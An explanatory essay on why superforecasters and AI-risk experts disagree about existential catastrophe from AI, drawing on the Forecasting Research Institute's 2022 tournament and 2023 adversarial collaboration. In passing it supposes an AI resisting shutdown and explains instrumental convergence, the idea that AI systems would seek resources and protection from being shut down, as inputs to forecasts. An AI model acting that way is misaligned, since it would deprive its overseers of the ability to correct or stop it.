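# Why forecasters disagree about long-run AI risk: what near-term questions explain and what they do not

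## The disagreement and two ways to explain it

Forecasts of catastrophe from artificial intelligence (AI) give the probability that AI will wipe out humanity or permanently cripple it by some date, usually 2100. Well-informed people make very different forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to elicit and score such judgments, has been documenting these differences since 2022 and looking for their causes.

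The starkest contrast comes from a study in the spring of 2023, a follow-up to a larger tournament the year before. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, FRI, March 2024) reports on the study, which brought together two groups of eleven people. The skeptic group was mostly superforecasters, generalists with a proven record of accurate forecasts, and its median forecast at the start was a 0.1% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The concerned group was made up of experts on AI or on threats to humanity, and its median was 25%. The study defined an existential catastrophe as human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse, in which either the population stays below one million or world output stays below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years, beginning before 2100.

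The medians differ by a factor of 250. FRI recruited people who disagreed, so the figure measures the distance between two camps and not the spread of informed opinion at large, but a gap this large is still odd. Unfamiliarity with the other side's case looks like a poor explanation. At the end of the project, participants wrote down the best arguments on both sides, and each group's account of its opponents' case mostly matched the opponents' own. Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that understanding an argument deeply may take more than being able to summarise it.

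Superforecasters have an impressive record, but on a different sort of question from long-run AI risk. We therefore still need to explain the disagreement, rather than simply trust the camp with the better record.

### What superforecasters have a record of

The term "superforecaster" dates from forecasting tournaments run from 2011 to 2015 by IARPA, the research arm of the US intelligence community. Five university teams competed to predict world events, and the Good Judgment Project, which relied on volunteers from all over the world, won every year. In *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*, Mellers, McCoy and colleagues (2023), some of whom worked on the project, describe its superforecasters as the most accurate 2% of forecasters in each tournament year. The questions concerned the near future and had clear answers. *Compromising improves forecasting*, a reanalysis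 of the project's data, gives two examples from 2011: whether Joseph Kabila would still be president of the Democratic Republic of the Congo at the end of January 2012, and whether a foreign military force would fire on, invade or enter Iran before September 2012.

In the best-known result, the Good Judgment Project as a whole beat a prediction market of intelligence analysts with access to classified information. In a prediction market, people bet on future events, and the prices serve as forecasts. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* quotes a margin of 25 or 30 percent.

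Good Judgment Inc, the project's commercial successor, later published a longer study in a white paper, *Superforecasters* (Karvetski 2021). It compared 219 superforecasters with about 14,000 members of a public forecasting site on 108 questions over six years, pairing forecasts made on the same question on the same day. Karvetski used the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the stated probabilities and what happened. In his version, a perfect forecast scores 0, always answering fifty-fifty scores 0.5, and complete certainty in the wrong outcome scores 2. Superforecasters averaged 0.166 and the public 0.259. Forecasters are well calibrated if events they give a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Superforecasters did better on this measure too, missing the observed frequencies by 1.4 percentage points on average, compared with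 6.8 for the public. The company was evaluating its own product, but the method is fair and the margin is wide.

This may not hold for forecasts about 2100. The average question in Karvetski's set stayed open for 214 days, and most forecasts in the original tournaments looked only one to six months ahead. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* concludes that those forecasts provide little evidence about horizons of ten years or more. Open Philanthropy later funded the 2023 study.

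Calibration results are also hard to apply to very small probabilities. The dispute over AI is partly about whether a forecast of 0.1% should be 1% or 5%, and an average calibration error of 1.4 percentage points is fourteen times the skeptics' median forecast. That average covers the whole probability scale, and the error near zero may well be smaller. But distinguishing a forecaster who is right to say 0.1% from one who should have said 1% would take several hundred resolved questions with probabilities that low, and Karvetski had 108 questions of every kind.

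*Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) is a rare direct test of long-range forecasting. It scores predictions that forecasters made in 1988 and 1997 about the following 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which states would openly acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would change. Accuracy fell with distance on both topics, and fell faster on borders. Everyone overestimated the spread of nuclear weapons, but specialists did so less than generalists. Tetlock and colleagues had expected the opposite, that specialists would exaggerate the dangers they study, which is a charge skeptics might bring against AI researchers.

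The samples were small (13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997), and the researchers chose slow-moving subjects because forecasters had some chance of being right about them. Forecasters also had to answer in steps of ten percentage points and round anything closer to zero than to 10% down to zero, so the probabilities AI skeptics give would all have been recorded as zero. The 1997 questions included nuclear war within a hundred years, and nobody can fully score those answers until 2097.

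AI catastrophe is even harder to forecast because there are no past cases to count. Mellers and colleagues make a similar point about nuclear weapons, a much more familiar danger. Anyone estimating in 2023 whether Russia would use them in Ukraine could look to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, but the circumstances differed and there were few other precedents. So the superforecasters' record is a reason to take their forecasts for 2100 seriously, but it doesn't settle the disagreement. The nuclear and border results also don't provide a general rule for choosing between specialists and generalists.

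### Conditional forecasts

Nobody can yet check forecasts for 2100, so researchers look for nearer events that bear on them. The ultimate question, U, is whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. A *crux*, C, is a nearer question whose answer is expected to change someone's forecast of U. A *conditional forecast* is the probability a person would give to U after learning the answer to C.

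A person's conditional forecasts and overall forecast have to fit together. The rule is the law of total probability:

P(U) = P(C) × P(U given C) + P(not-C) × P(U given not-C)

Today's forecast of U must equal the average of the forecasts one would hold after a yes and after a no, weighted by how likely each answer is. In an example from Rosenberg and colleagues, a concerned forecaster starts at 25% and sees a 20% chance that some reassuring development will occur by 2030. Her forecast will drop to 6.2% if it occurs and rise to 29.7% if it does not. The weighted average is 0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7%, or 25%.

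The forecast in the example has a one-in-five chance of falling by 18.8 points and a four-in-five chance of rising by 4.7, so its expected change is zero. Nobody can coherently expect to be less worried, on average, in 2030 than today; anyone who did should lower the forecast now. A very low forecast also leaves little room for expected movement. As Rosenberg and colleagues note, a skeptic at 0.1% cannot consistently give more than a 10% chance to ending up above 1%, since a 10% chance of a 1% forecast already contributes 0.1% to the average. By the same arithmetic, she can give at most a 0.4% chance to ever reaching the concerned group's 25%, so however open-minded she is, she must be nearly certain that no evidence will persuade her to agree with them.

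### The parameter reading and the worldview reading

On the *parameter reading*, the camps share a picture of how AI could cause a catastrophe but differ over quantities such as dates and probabilities. Modest differences in these quantities could produce very different forecasts. In an invented example, a worried and a doubtful forecaster agree that catastrophe requires four steps: AI far more capable than humans arrives, it pursues goals that conflict with human survival, countermeasures fail, and too few people survive to recover. The worried forecaster gives each step a 70% chance, provided the earlier ones have happened, and the doubtful one gives each 17.5%. They differ by a factor of four at every step, which is not unusual for questions this hard. Multiplying the probabilities gives forecasts of 24% and 0.09%, which are further apart than those of the two groups in 2023.

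The *worldview reading* traces the disagreement to more basic differences in what the camps count as evidence, which precedents they apply and whose judgment they trust, so they respond differently to the same facts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, a summary of the 2023 study, illustrates this with two starting points. Someone who starts from the observation that the world usually changes slowly will find rapid human extinction far-fetched, while someone who starts from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived will find it natural to fear once AI is much more capable than people. Better estimates of dates and probabilities would not settle which precedent to start from.

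What should one expect to see if one reading or the other is right?

Near-term questions offer the clearest test of the two explanations. If the camps differ only over parameters that events will soon reveal, they should disagree about how likely a development is but agree about what it would mean. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of AI that writes code to improve itself. Two people might disagree about when it will arrive but agree that it would put humanity in serious danger. Their forecasts of U should then converge once both assume it has arrived. If the camps differ in worldview, their forecasts can still differ under that assumption. For example, two people could give the same probability that an AI will resist being shut down and still draw different conclusions from the event. A person who already expects dangerous AI may imagine a system defying powerful governments, while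 a person who does not may imagine a fault that engineers fix within the week.

Bayes' rule makes that last case precise. Learning that C has happened multiplies a person's forecast of U by P(C given U) divided by P(C). If two people agree on P(C) but C multiplies their forecasts by different factors, they must disagree about P(C given U), which is how likely C would be in a world where catastrophe follows. They therefore have different pictures of how the catastrophe would come about.

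Discussion should reduce disagreement more on the parameter reading. Estimates of dates and probabilities rest on information and arguments that forecasters can share, so sharing them ought to bring the estimates closer together. If forecasters differ instead over how much a long theoretical argument should weigh against the historical record, each can fully understand the other's argument without changing their forecast. However, a failure to converge doesn't settle which reading is right. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, observe that it would be puzzling among ideal reasoners who update by Bayes' rule, but less so among people who look for confirmation of what they already believe, on questions where embarrassing feedback is remote. This tendency to seek confirmation is a third possible explanation, and it can operate under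 either reading.

Even when forecasters share a picture, a new fact does not always narrow the gap between them. In the four-step example, if the far more capable AI arrives, the worried forecaster goes from 24% to 34% and the doubtful one from 0.09% to 0.54%. The ratio between their forecasts falls from 256 to 64, but the gap grows from about 24 percentage points to about 34. The parameter reading does imply that the forecasts come together as more of the steps are settled. For that claim to be informative, they must come together well before the end, because everybody will agree once a catastrophe has happened or 2100 has passed without one.

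The two readings overlap. Any worldview can be written as a set of probabilities, and a camp's view of which precedents apply will affect its estimates. A more serious difficulty is that the decisive parameters may not be observable by 2030. Two people could then agree about everything in the near term, share a picture of the danger, and still make very different conditional forecasts because they disagree about the 2050s. Rosenberg and colleagues treat differing long-run expectations as a separate hypothesis from differing expectations up to 2030 and from differing worldviews. This hypothesis belongs to the parameter reading, but on any question that resolves by 2030, a long-run disagreement can look just like a difference in worldview.

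Telling the two explanations apart requires other evidence, such as the reasons people give, their forecasts for later dates, and their habits on other subjects. If people in the concerned camp trust long chains of theoretical argument because of their worldview, they should trust them on other subjects too. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary argued that people who trust such arguments only about AI may be engaged in special pleading for an idea they are attached to.

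### Why the choice matters

Whether waiting for evidence is likely to settle the dispute depends on which explanation is right. If the camps disagree about things that will be visible by 2030, a government or funder can write good questions now, watch how they resolve, and expect informed opinion to converge. If they disagree about parameters that concern later decades, evidence will come but may be too late to act on, and an uneventful 2030 would do little to persuade either side. If they differ in worldview, each camp may spend years fitting new facts into what it already believes. Policymakers would then need a way to act despite lasting disagreement, and it would be unwise to postpone decisions until the experts agree.

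FRI asks how much people should trust a camp's forecast for 2100 if its forecasts for 2030 prove mostly correct. The answer depends partly on which explanation is right. If the camps share a picture of the world, part of the answer is mechanical, because each resolved question replaces an estimate with a fact and both camps can work out what follows. If their worldviews differ, near-term accuracy is evidence about a camp's way of thinking, and people still have to judge whether a way of thinking that works over seven years also works over seventy-seven.

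## 2022: the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The 2023 study followed a larger project, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which FRI ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants, 89 superforecasters and 80 domain experts, forecast threats to humanity from AI, nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and other causes. According to *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, FRI wanted to find out whether people with opposing views could persuade each other, and whether accuracy about the near future goes together with particular forecasts about the distant future. The first question bears directly on the choice between the parameter reading and the worldview reading, since discussion should narrow a disagreement over parameters more than one over worldviews.

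### How the tournament worked

Most of the experts worked in academic departments, research labs or think tanks, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which uses the tournament's forecasts to estimate the danger of biological catastrophes. FRI acknowledges that they were not a random sample of their fields. *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, a call for participants on the Effective Altruism Forum, asked volunteers to first answer some questions about their views on existential risk. Many effective altruists regard AI as one of the main threats to humanity, so a notice there was likely to attract experts who were already worried.

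The tournament had 59 questions. Some would resolve within three years, some in about ten, and others only after thirty years or more. Participants first made forecasts alone. FRI then put superforecasters and experts into separate online groups. In the third stage, it merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and the members of the merged groups debated the questions again and submitted new individual forecasts. Forecasting closed on 31 October 2022, after a fourth stage.

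Tournaments usually pay for accuracy, which was difficult to do for forecasts of existential risk. Nobody could collect a prize for correctly predicting extinction, and few participants would live to collect one for correctly predicting survival to 2100. A few months earlier, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary tournaments suit this subject badly because feedback is slow and good proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find. FRI therefore paid for accuracy on nearer events that might lead towards a disaster, such as a small pandemic or a limited nuclear exchange. It also paid for persuasion. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, another FRI summary, explains that the aim was to reward explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

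FRI used reciprocal scoring for questions whose outcomes will not be known for decades. This method rewards forecasters for predicting other people's forecasts. If a superforecaster predicts that the experts' median for extinction by 2100 will be 4%, for example, FRI can check her prediction as soon as the experts have submitted their forecasts. The method assumes that if the other panel is accurate and honest, the best way to predict its answer is to think hard about the question itself. In an earlier randomised experiment, forecasters scored this way were about as accurate as those scored with the Brier rule.

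That experiment had to use questions whose answers soon became known, and the reasoning behind the method is weaker when two panels persistently disagree. A skeptic who still believes 0.1% can earn the reward by reading the experts' arguments and correctly predicting that they will say 3%, which takes a different skill from predicting the future.

The same problem affects one of the tournament's more quotable results. In *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, FRI reports that the participants who best predicted other people's forecasts gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. This might be because better judges are less worried, or because people often assume that others think as they do. In the second case, anyone whose own forecast lies near the middle of the group will predict the group well without any special insight. Karger and colleagues found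 that participants who were very worried about AI overestimated how worried the others were, as one would expect if they were partly projecting their own views.

### What the two groups forecast

The tournament defined a catastrophe as an event that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years, and extinction as the population falling below 5,000. In his blog post *The Extinction Tournament*, Scott Alexander (2023) observes that both thresholds are very hard to meet. The Black Death and the conquests of Genghis Khan each killed about 20% of humanity, but over decades. A nuclear war would probably leave survivors in bunkers and remote places. The 2023 study's definition also covered some permanent collapses with more than 5,000 survivors, so forecasts from the two projects are not directly comparable.

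These were the median forecasts for 2100:

| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |

The experts in the first two rows come from every field in the tournament, and those in the last two are the AI experts. Experts and superforecasters both thought AI was the most likely cause of extinction. Although they disagreed about how dangerous it is, both groups named it as a priority for additional resources.

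The experts' median estimate of the risk of human extinction from AI was about eight times the superforecasters'. This gap is much smaller than the factor of 250 in the 2023 study, but still large for two groups that had debated the subject for months.

The medians also suggest that the two groups disagreed much more about whether AI would cause a catastrophe than about how bad one would get. Dividing the forecast for AI extinction by the forecast for AI catastrophe gives the chance that a catastrophe caused by AI would lead to extinction. This is about 18% for the superforecasters and 25% for the experts. The experts' median forecast for an AI catastrophe, however, was between five and six times as high as the superforecasters'. The calculation is only approximate because medians for different questions can come from different people.

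The superforecasters' median probability of human extinction from AI was 0.0001% by 2030, 0.03% by 2050 and 0.38% by 2100. The AI experts' medians were 0.02%, 1.1% and 3%. The experts' median was 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030 and about 8 times for 2100, although the gap in percentage points grew. Both groups placed most of the risk after 2050 (more than nine-tenths of it for the superforecasters and nearly two-thirds for the experts), and almost all of it later than anyone can check soon.

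Disagreement within each group was even larger than disagreement between the groups. Of the 88 superforecasters who forecast AI extinction by 2100, the most worried gave a probability about 100 billion times that of the least worried. Most of the 29 AI experts who answered gave probabilities ranging from one in a thousand to near certainty. One could therefore infer rather little about a person's forecast from whether they were a superforecaster or an expert, so comparing the most and least worried participants, whatever their background, is a better way to study the causes of the disagreement than comparing the two medians.

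### How little the forecasts moved

Few participants changed their minds during four months of argument. FRI reports that this was true even of the most active participants, and even though people could earn money for persuading others. Karger and colleagues conclude that neither side materially changed the other's views. Their 2023 working paper, *Forecasting existential risks*, calls this the project's most puzzling scientific result, since participants had exchanged millions of words and thousands of forecasts.

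On a question about the computing power behind AI in 2030, the experts began far above the superforecasters and lowered their forecasts after discussion, while the superforecasters raised theirs by less. So participants would revise their numbers when the subject was a measurable trend. These revisions did not necessarily make the forecasts more accurate, because the superforecasters' figure may have been too low and drawn the experts in the wrong direction.

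Drop-outs make the movement between stages harder to interpret. About 51% of the experts and 19% of the superforecasters left before the end, which would leave roughly 39 experts and 72 superforecasters. The experts' starting and final medians therefore describe partly different people. If the less worried experts left, those who remained could each have moved towards the superforecasters without changing the group's median. FRI's finding about the most active participants is more informative, because those people stayed and argued.

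The forecasters' failure to converge is evidence against a simple version of the parameter reading, in which each side has facts that the other lacks and they share them through discussion. It is weaker evidence if the discussion was poor, as several critics argued.

### Agreement about the near future

FRI examined whether the participants most concerned about AI risk expected much faster AI progress during the 2020s than the least concerned, which would explain much of their disagreement about long-run risk. It compared the two groups' forecasts on 45 shorter-run indicators and found surprisingly high levels of agreement.

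Comparisons between superforecasters and experts show a similar pattern, with some exceptions. The groups differed little or not at all on how well AI would do by 2030 on three standard tests: MATH (competition problems), Massive Multitask Language Understanding (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (comprehension of long texts). They differed more on when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The superforecasters' median was 2035 and the experts' was 2030. Five years is a modest difference on a scale running to 2100, but from 2022 it means a wait of thirteen years instead of eight. The groups were fifteen years apart on when an AI would pass a demanding version of the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a human in conversation: 2060 for the superforecasters and 2045 for the experts.

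The two groups' near-term agreement also meant that near-term outcomes could do little to show which group was right. In 2025, FRI scored 38 of the tournament's questions in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* and found the groups about equally accurate overall.

Part of the remaining disagreement concerned artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities. The tournament asked when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI existed. Both groups thought this likely by 2100, but the superforecasters gave it only about a 20% chance by 2050. When FRI asked the superforecasters in a later survey to suppose that AGI would exist by 2070, their median probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 rose from 0.38% to 1%.

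This is a conditional forecast, a type that later became central to FRI's work. It allows a rough test of whether the superforecasters saw less risk only because they expected AGI later. If so, assuming that AGI arrives by 2070 should have raised their forecast to the experts' figure. It rose to only a third of that figure, and the experts would presumably have raised their own forecast under the same assumption. Expected arrival dates therefore explain some of the gap, but at least a factor of three remains when both groups assume AGI by 2070.

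Participants agreed about the short term but disagreed about the long term. Karger and colleagues see this as a sign that participants were seeking to confirm what they already believed. Those most worried about AI made particularly extreme long-run forecasts, but not short-run forecasts, which would soon be checked against events.

The pattern fits this explanation, but also a simpler one. Many people who fear AI think the danger begins once systems become much more capable than humans. Someone with that view has reason to make unusual predictions about 2100 but not about test scores in 2030. The same pattern would therefore appear if the worried participants were perfectly rational and simply had different estimates for the 2050s. The tournament can't distinguish between these explanations because both would produce the same answers to its questions. FRI had also chosen the questions to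 cover four subjects broadly, not to separate worried people from calm ones.

Participants who gave high probabilities for one kind of disaster tended to do so for the others, which also favours the worldview reading. In 80,000 Hours' interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger suggests that an underlying belief about how fragile or resilient the world is may account for this pattern. A disagreement about when AGI will arrive would not explain why the same people also disagree about nuclear war. However, a habit of giving higher or lower numbers might also explain the pattern, and a separate survey that FRI ran alongside the tournament gives some reason to take that possibility seriously.

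### Percentages and odds

FRI asked 912 college graduates some of the questions it had asked the tournament's participants. When they answered in percentages, their median probability of human extinction by 2100 was 5%, and their median for extinction caused by AI was 2%. These figures are close to the experts' 6% and 3%.

In a follow-up survey of the same sample, FRI first showed people ten examples of probabilities, including 1 in 2 for a coin landing tails, 1 in 300,000 for dying from lightning in one's lifetime, and 1 in 10 million for a newborn American becoming president. It then asked them to fill in the X in "a 1-in-X chance" instead of giving a percentage. The median fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million for extinction by 2100, and from 2% to 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI. The new medians are 750,000 and 600,000 times lower, respectively.

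The phrasing of a question shouldn't change a considered estimate by a factor of 600,000. Most respondents probably had no settled number in mind and based their answers on whatever the question offered. People asked for a percentage tend to answer between 1 and 99, and someone who means "very unlikely" may write 1% or 2%. People shown a list that ends at one in 10 million tend to give much smaller answers. FRI changed the format and the examples at the same time, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Repeating it with the same examples expressed as percentages, or with odds and more ordinary examples, would separate them.

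The tournament's participants were probably less easily swayed by wording than the public, because superforecasters work with probabilities constantly and many of the experts had thought about these risks for years. The superforecasters' median of 0.0001% for 2030 shows that they, at least, were willing to write very small numbers in percentages. But the survey did not test either group, and even a much weaker effect would matter. If the change of wording moved the experts' AI forecasts a thousand times less than it moved the public's, it would still move them by a factor of 600. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Karger says that researchers do not yet know how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events, and that the tournament's numbers could be too high or too low.

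Both groups answered in the same format, so wording can't easily explain their disagreement unless it affected one group much more than the other. It does affect how much weight to put on the exact size of a small forecast. Suppose a skeptic who says 0.1% would have said 1 in 100,000 if FRI had asked for odds. The ratio between a worried forecaster's 25% and her forecast would grow from 250 to 25,000, but the gap in percentage points would grow only from 24.9 to just under 25. Measures of disagreement in percentage points are therefore much less sensitive to wording than ratios are, provided that the wording doesn't also change the worried forecaster's answer.

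### Criticisms of the tournament

When FRI published the results in 2023, some people who were more worried about AI than either group looked for reasons to discount them. Alexander, who put the chance of AI extinction at 33%, considered several. He did not think the incentives explained the results. Most of the money had rewarded predictions about things other than extinction, but he trusted people with good records to answer the extinction questions honestly. He also thought the participants had shown basic competence, because both groups used historical data sensibly where it existed. For example, the experts put the chance of a severe natural pandemic at 8% and the superforecasters at 4%, and he considered both estimates reasonable given the historical record. The groups disagreed mainly about events with no precedent.

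Alexander was more inclined to think the results were out of date. Participants made their forecasts before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023. The superforecasters' median forecast for the cost of the most expensive AI training run by 2024 was $35 million, but a leak had already put GPT-4's cost at $63 million. On Metaculus, a public forecasting site, the probability of an AI catastrophe had risen from 6% to 15% since the summer of 2022. Alexander calculated that a proportional rise would take the superforecasters' estimate to about 5%. But he doubted they would move so far, since most of them already expected AGI by 2100 and disagreed with him about what it would do. FRI had also gone back to a few of the forecasters in May 2023, and most had not changed their minds. He concluded that the disagreement was real and lowered his own estimate to between 20% and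 25%.

Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part and worried more about AI than most participants, made a more damaging criticism. Alexander quotes his account at length. McCluskey noticed nobody with substantial machine learning expertise among the people he dealt with. As far as he could tell, FRI had chosen experts because they had a respectable publication on some catastrophic risk, and he thought he knew as much about AI risk as any of them. He also thought the tournament spread its debates over too many questions. FRI asked participants to concentrate on at least 15 assigned questions and encouraged them to look at more. He would have preferred to spend the time on a few central issues, such as when AGI would become dangerous if its goals conflicted with ours, and how suddenly it would go from human to superhuman ability.

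According to McCluskey, many superforecasters suspected that recent progress in AI was another round of hype, like those that had led to disappointment before, and he could not get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. One of them believed that AI could not understand causality. McCluskey pointed him to the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed a mathematical theory of cause and effect, and the man began to think that the problem might be solvable. McCluskey suspected that the man had similar objections that they never discussed.

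If this was typical, the failure to converge is much less puzzling. People can't exchange information about dates and mechanisms they never discuss, so a lack of movement would tell us little about whether their worldviews differ. McCluskey guessed that about half of the disagreement came from different expectations of how powerful AI would become this century. This fits the survey about AGI by 2070 reasonably well, since a fall in the ratio from eight to three is about half of the distance to agreement on a logarithmic scale. However, he saw only a small part of the tournament, and the superforecasters' appeal to earlier hype was itself an argument from precedent, which they might have kept after a much longer conversation.

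Damien Laird, another critic, pointed out that participation faded during the tournament. The drop-out figures support this for the experts. Superforecasters and experts met only in the later stages, so their discussions depended on which experts remained, and a superforecaster on a team without an active AI specialist had no specialist to learn from.

These objections all imply that the views of people who know the subject should move closer together if they have enough time to discuss only AI. FRI designed its 2023 study partly to test this.

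## Spring 2023: skeptics and concerned researchers spend eight weeks together

The 2023 study was smaller than the tournament and dealt only with AI. In April and May, FRI paid 22 people with opposing views to spend eight weeks working out why they disagreed. They used a method called adversarial collaboration, in which opponents do research together. Each side first shows that it can describe the other's views fairly, often in front of a neutral umpire. They then agree in advance what evidence would move each side towards the other's position, which makes the result harder for either side to dismiss.

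Scholars mostly use adversarial collaboration to settle disputes with experiments they design together. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) surveyed and interviewed 29 scholars from 13 such projects for *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*. These scholars rarely abandoned their original theories even after seeing the data, though many came to understand the dispute better. One said that people "don't seem to change their minds much". All 29 had finished or nearly finished their projects, so the survey excludes collaborations that broke down.

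FRI's participants looked for tests they could agree on, but they had no experiment to run, and most of the tests they found were events that would or would not happen by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that discussion and online comments gave participants little new evidence about the future of AI. The fact that participants' views changed little over eight weeks is therefore weaker evidence of stubbornness than it would be if they had seen a decisive result.

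### Who took part and what they did

All eleven skeptics came from the 2022 tournament, where they had put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%. FRI picked people who had explained their forecasts well and worked well with others. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. They had already been through one long debate and still gave low forecasts, so they were probably harder to persuade than newcomers.

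For the concerned group, FRI wanted people who put the risk above 10% and could explain why. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, recommended the first candidates. FRI then searched more widely among AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, including people from the research organisations Rethink Priorities and Epoch. Like the skeptics, several members of this group had strong public records on short-run forecasting questions.

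FRI gave the skeptics extra preparation. It asked them to read *Most Important Century*, an essay series by Open Philanthropy's co-founder Holden Karnofsky, and other material on AI risk that Open Philanthropy staff suggested. Most of them also attended three one-hour question sessions with experts from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and the UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. The study was therefore a better test of whether a full hearing of the case for concern would change skeptics' minds than of whether the skeptics' case would change the minds of concerned researchers.

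Most of the discussion took place on an online forum, where moderators started threads on the main disagreements and stepped in when exchanges became combative. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with one member of the other group. The two summarised each other's views and then tried to think of cruxes. FRI's staff moderated about 35 of these hour-long calls. A participant who kept to the schedule would have spent only about four hours talking directly to opponents.

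FRI asked participants to work three to ten hours a week and paid for up to ten. Over the eight weeks, the median skeptic worked 80 hours, the paid maximum, while the median concerned participant worked 31, not far above the minimum of 24. The skeptics' extra reading and question sessions account for some of the difference, but Rosenberg and colleagues report that skeptics also chose to spend more time on their forecasts and explanations.

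### Forecasts before and after

These were the groups' forecasts of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100:

| Group | Median | Mean | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics, start | 0.10% | 0.54% | 0.0000001% to 3% |
| Skeptics, end | 0.12% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned, start | 25% | 28.4% | 4% to 65% |
| Concerned, end | 20% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

Rosenberg and colleagues call this mild convergence. The ratio between the groups' median forecasts fell from 250 to about 167. However, both groups' mean forecasts fell by about 15%, so the concerned group's mean remained about 52 times the skeptics'. By that measure, both groups became slightly less worried but did not move closer together.

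The two groups' ranges did not overlap at either point, but they came close. By the end, the most worried skeptic was at 2% and the least worried member of the concerned group was at 2.4%. Each was much closer to the other than to the median of their own group.

Six members of the concerned group lowered their forecasts, and none raised them. Among the skeptics, five raised their forecasts, four lowered theirs, and one more raised theirs only to correct a typing error.

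Three of the six participants who became less worried gave policy responses to AI as their reason. Regulators and the public were then beginning to react to GPT-4. One participant lowered their estimate from 60% to 30%, partly because the change in public attitudes made a slowdown in AI research seem more likely. Another went from 25% to 20% because the relevant people were taking the risk more seriously than expected. A third went from 21% to 18% after thinking harder about regulation, which had played little part in their original estimate.

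These three changes total 38 percentage points. The group's mean fell by 4.6 points, which is a combined drop of about 51 points across eleven people, so participants who cited policy accounted for roughly three-quarters of the fall. The one person who halved a forecast of 60% accounted for more than half of the fall.

Of the other three, one had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arose. Another had moved some probability from existential catastrophe to an AI "takeover" that would fall short of one, and was not obviously less worried about AI. The third gave no reason. Little of the movement looks like persuasion, though the skeptics' arguments may have influenced the person who reconsidered regulation, since several skeptics insisted that people would respond to a growing danger.

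The policy updates fit the parameter reading fairly well. Events provide evidence about how society will respond to AI, and the early response surprised some of the concerned group. Skeptics who had expected a response all along had less reason to revise their forecasts when it began.

The same updates cast some doubt on conditional forecasts, the study's main tool. When FRI asked, concerned participants often expected to change their forecasts very little if particular policies were in place by 2030. Yet a few changed them substantially within weeks as policymakers began to pay attention. Rosenberg and colleagues consider this inconsistent. It may not be strictly inconsistent, because a broad change in political attitudes can matter more than any single law, but it suggests that people are not very good at predicting what will change their minds.

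*Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, a peer-reviewed article on the research, appeared in *Risk Analysis* in 2025. Its abstract, available on the Wharton School's *Philip Eyrikson Tetlock* page, describes two studies and gives no new figures for the risk by 2100. It no longer mentions mild convergence and reports that neither group changed its long-term estimates. This fairly describes how little the groups persuaded each other, but one median did fall from 25% to 20%. The broader conclusions are the same as in 2024, and the article calls for similar studies with other experts and on other topics.

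### Did the groups understand each other?

When participants listed the three best arguments on each side at the end of the project, the two groups' lists were much alike.

The skeptics' most common argument was that many separate things would have to go wrong in a short time. Yael, from the concerned group, put this as "Extinction looks conjunctive", meaning that it needs several events to happen together. (All participants' names are pseudonyms chosen by FRI.) Skeptics also emphasised how hard it would be to kill everybody. Zoe, also from the concerned group, agreed that this "is very hard" and added that an AI would probably have to want to do it. Gus, a skeptic, objected to risk assessments based on "thought experiments not evidence". Stella, on the concerned side, described the same objection more fully and arguably better: the case for existential risk relies on long chains of reasoning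 with no direct empirical evidence, uses vague concepts such as "intelligence", and belongs to a type of argument that is often wrong.

The skeptics could make the opposing case too. The concerned group argued that alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, is very hard, and that commercial and political incentives encourage developers to be careless. Kim, a skeptic, listed both points, writing that alignment is "unsolved/unsolvable" and that people won't deploy advanced AI safely even if they can. Both groups also mentioned instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as resources and protection from being shut down. Blake, another skeptic, criticised the skeptics' "smug dismissiveness" on this subject while writing from the concerned group's point of view.

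The lists did not match perfectly. Some skeptics argued that AI dangerous enough to cause extinction won't arrive by 2100, even if it comes eventually. FRI's list of the concerned group's summaries has no direct equivalent, although one member named the delays in building AI into the economy as the skeptics' most interesting point. Some skeptics thought one of the best arguments for concern was that people should be very cautious about extreme dangers even when they are unlikely. The concerned group emphasized this argument much less, perhaps because its members didn't think the danger was unlikely.

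FRI itself judged the match, and it knew who had written each summary. In a stricter test, members of each group would try to distinguish genuine arguments from opponents' summaries with the names removed.

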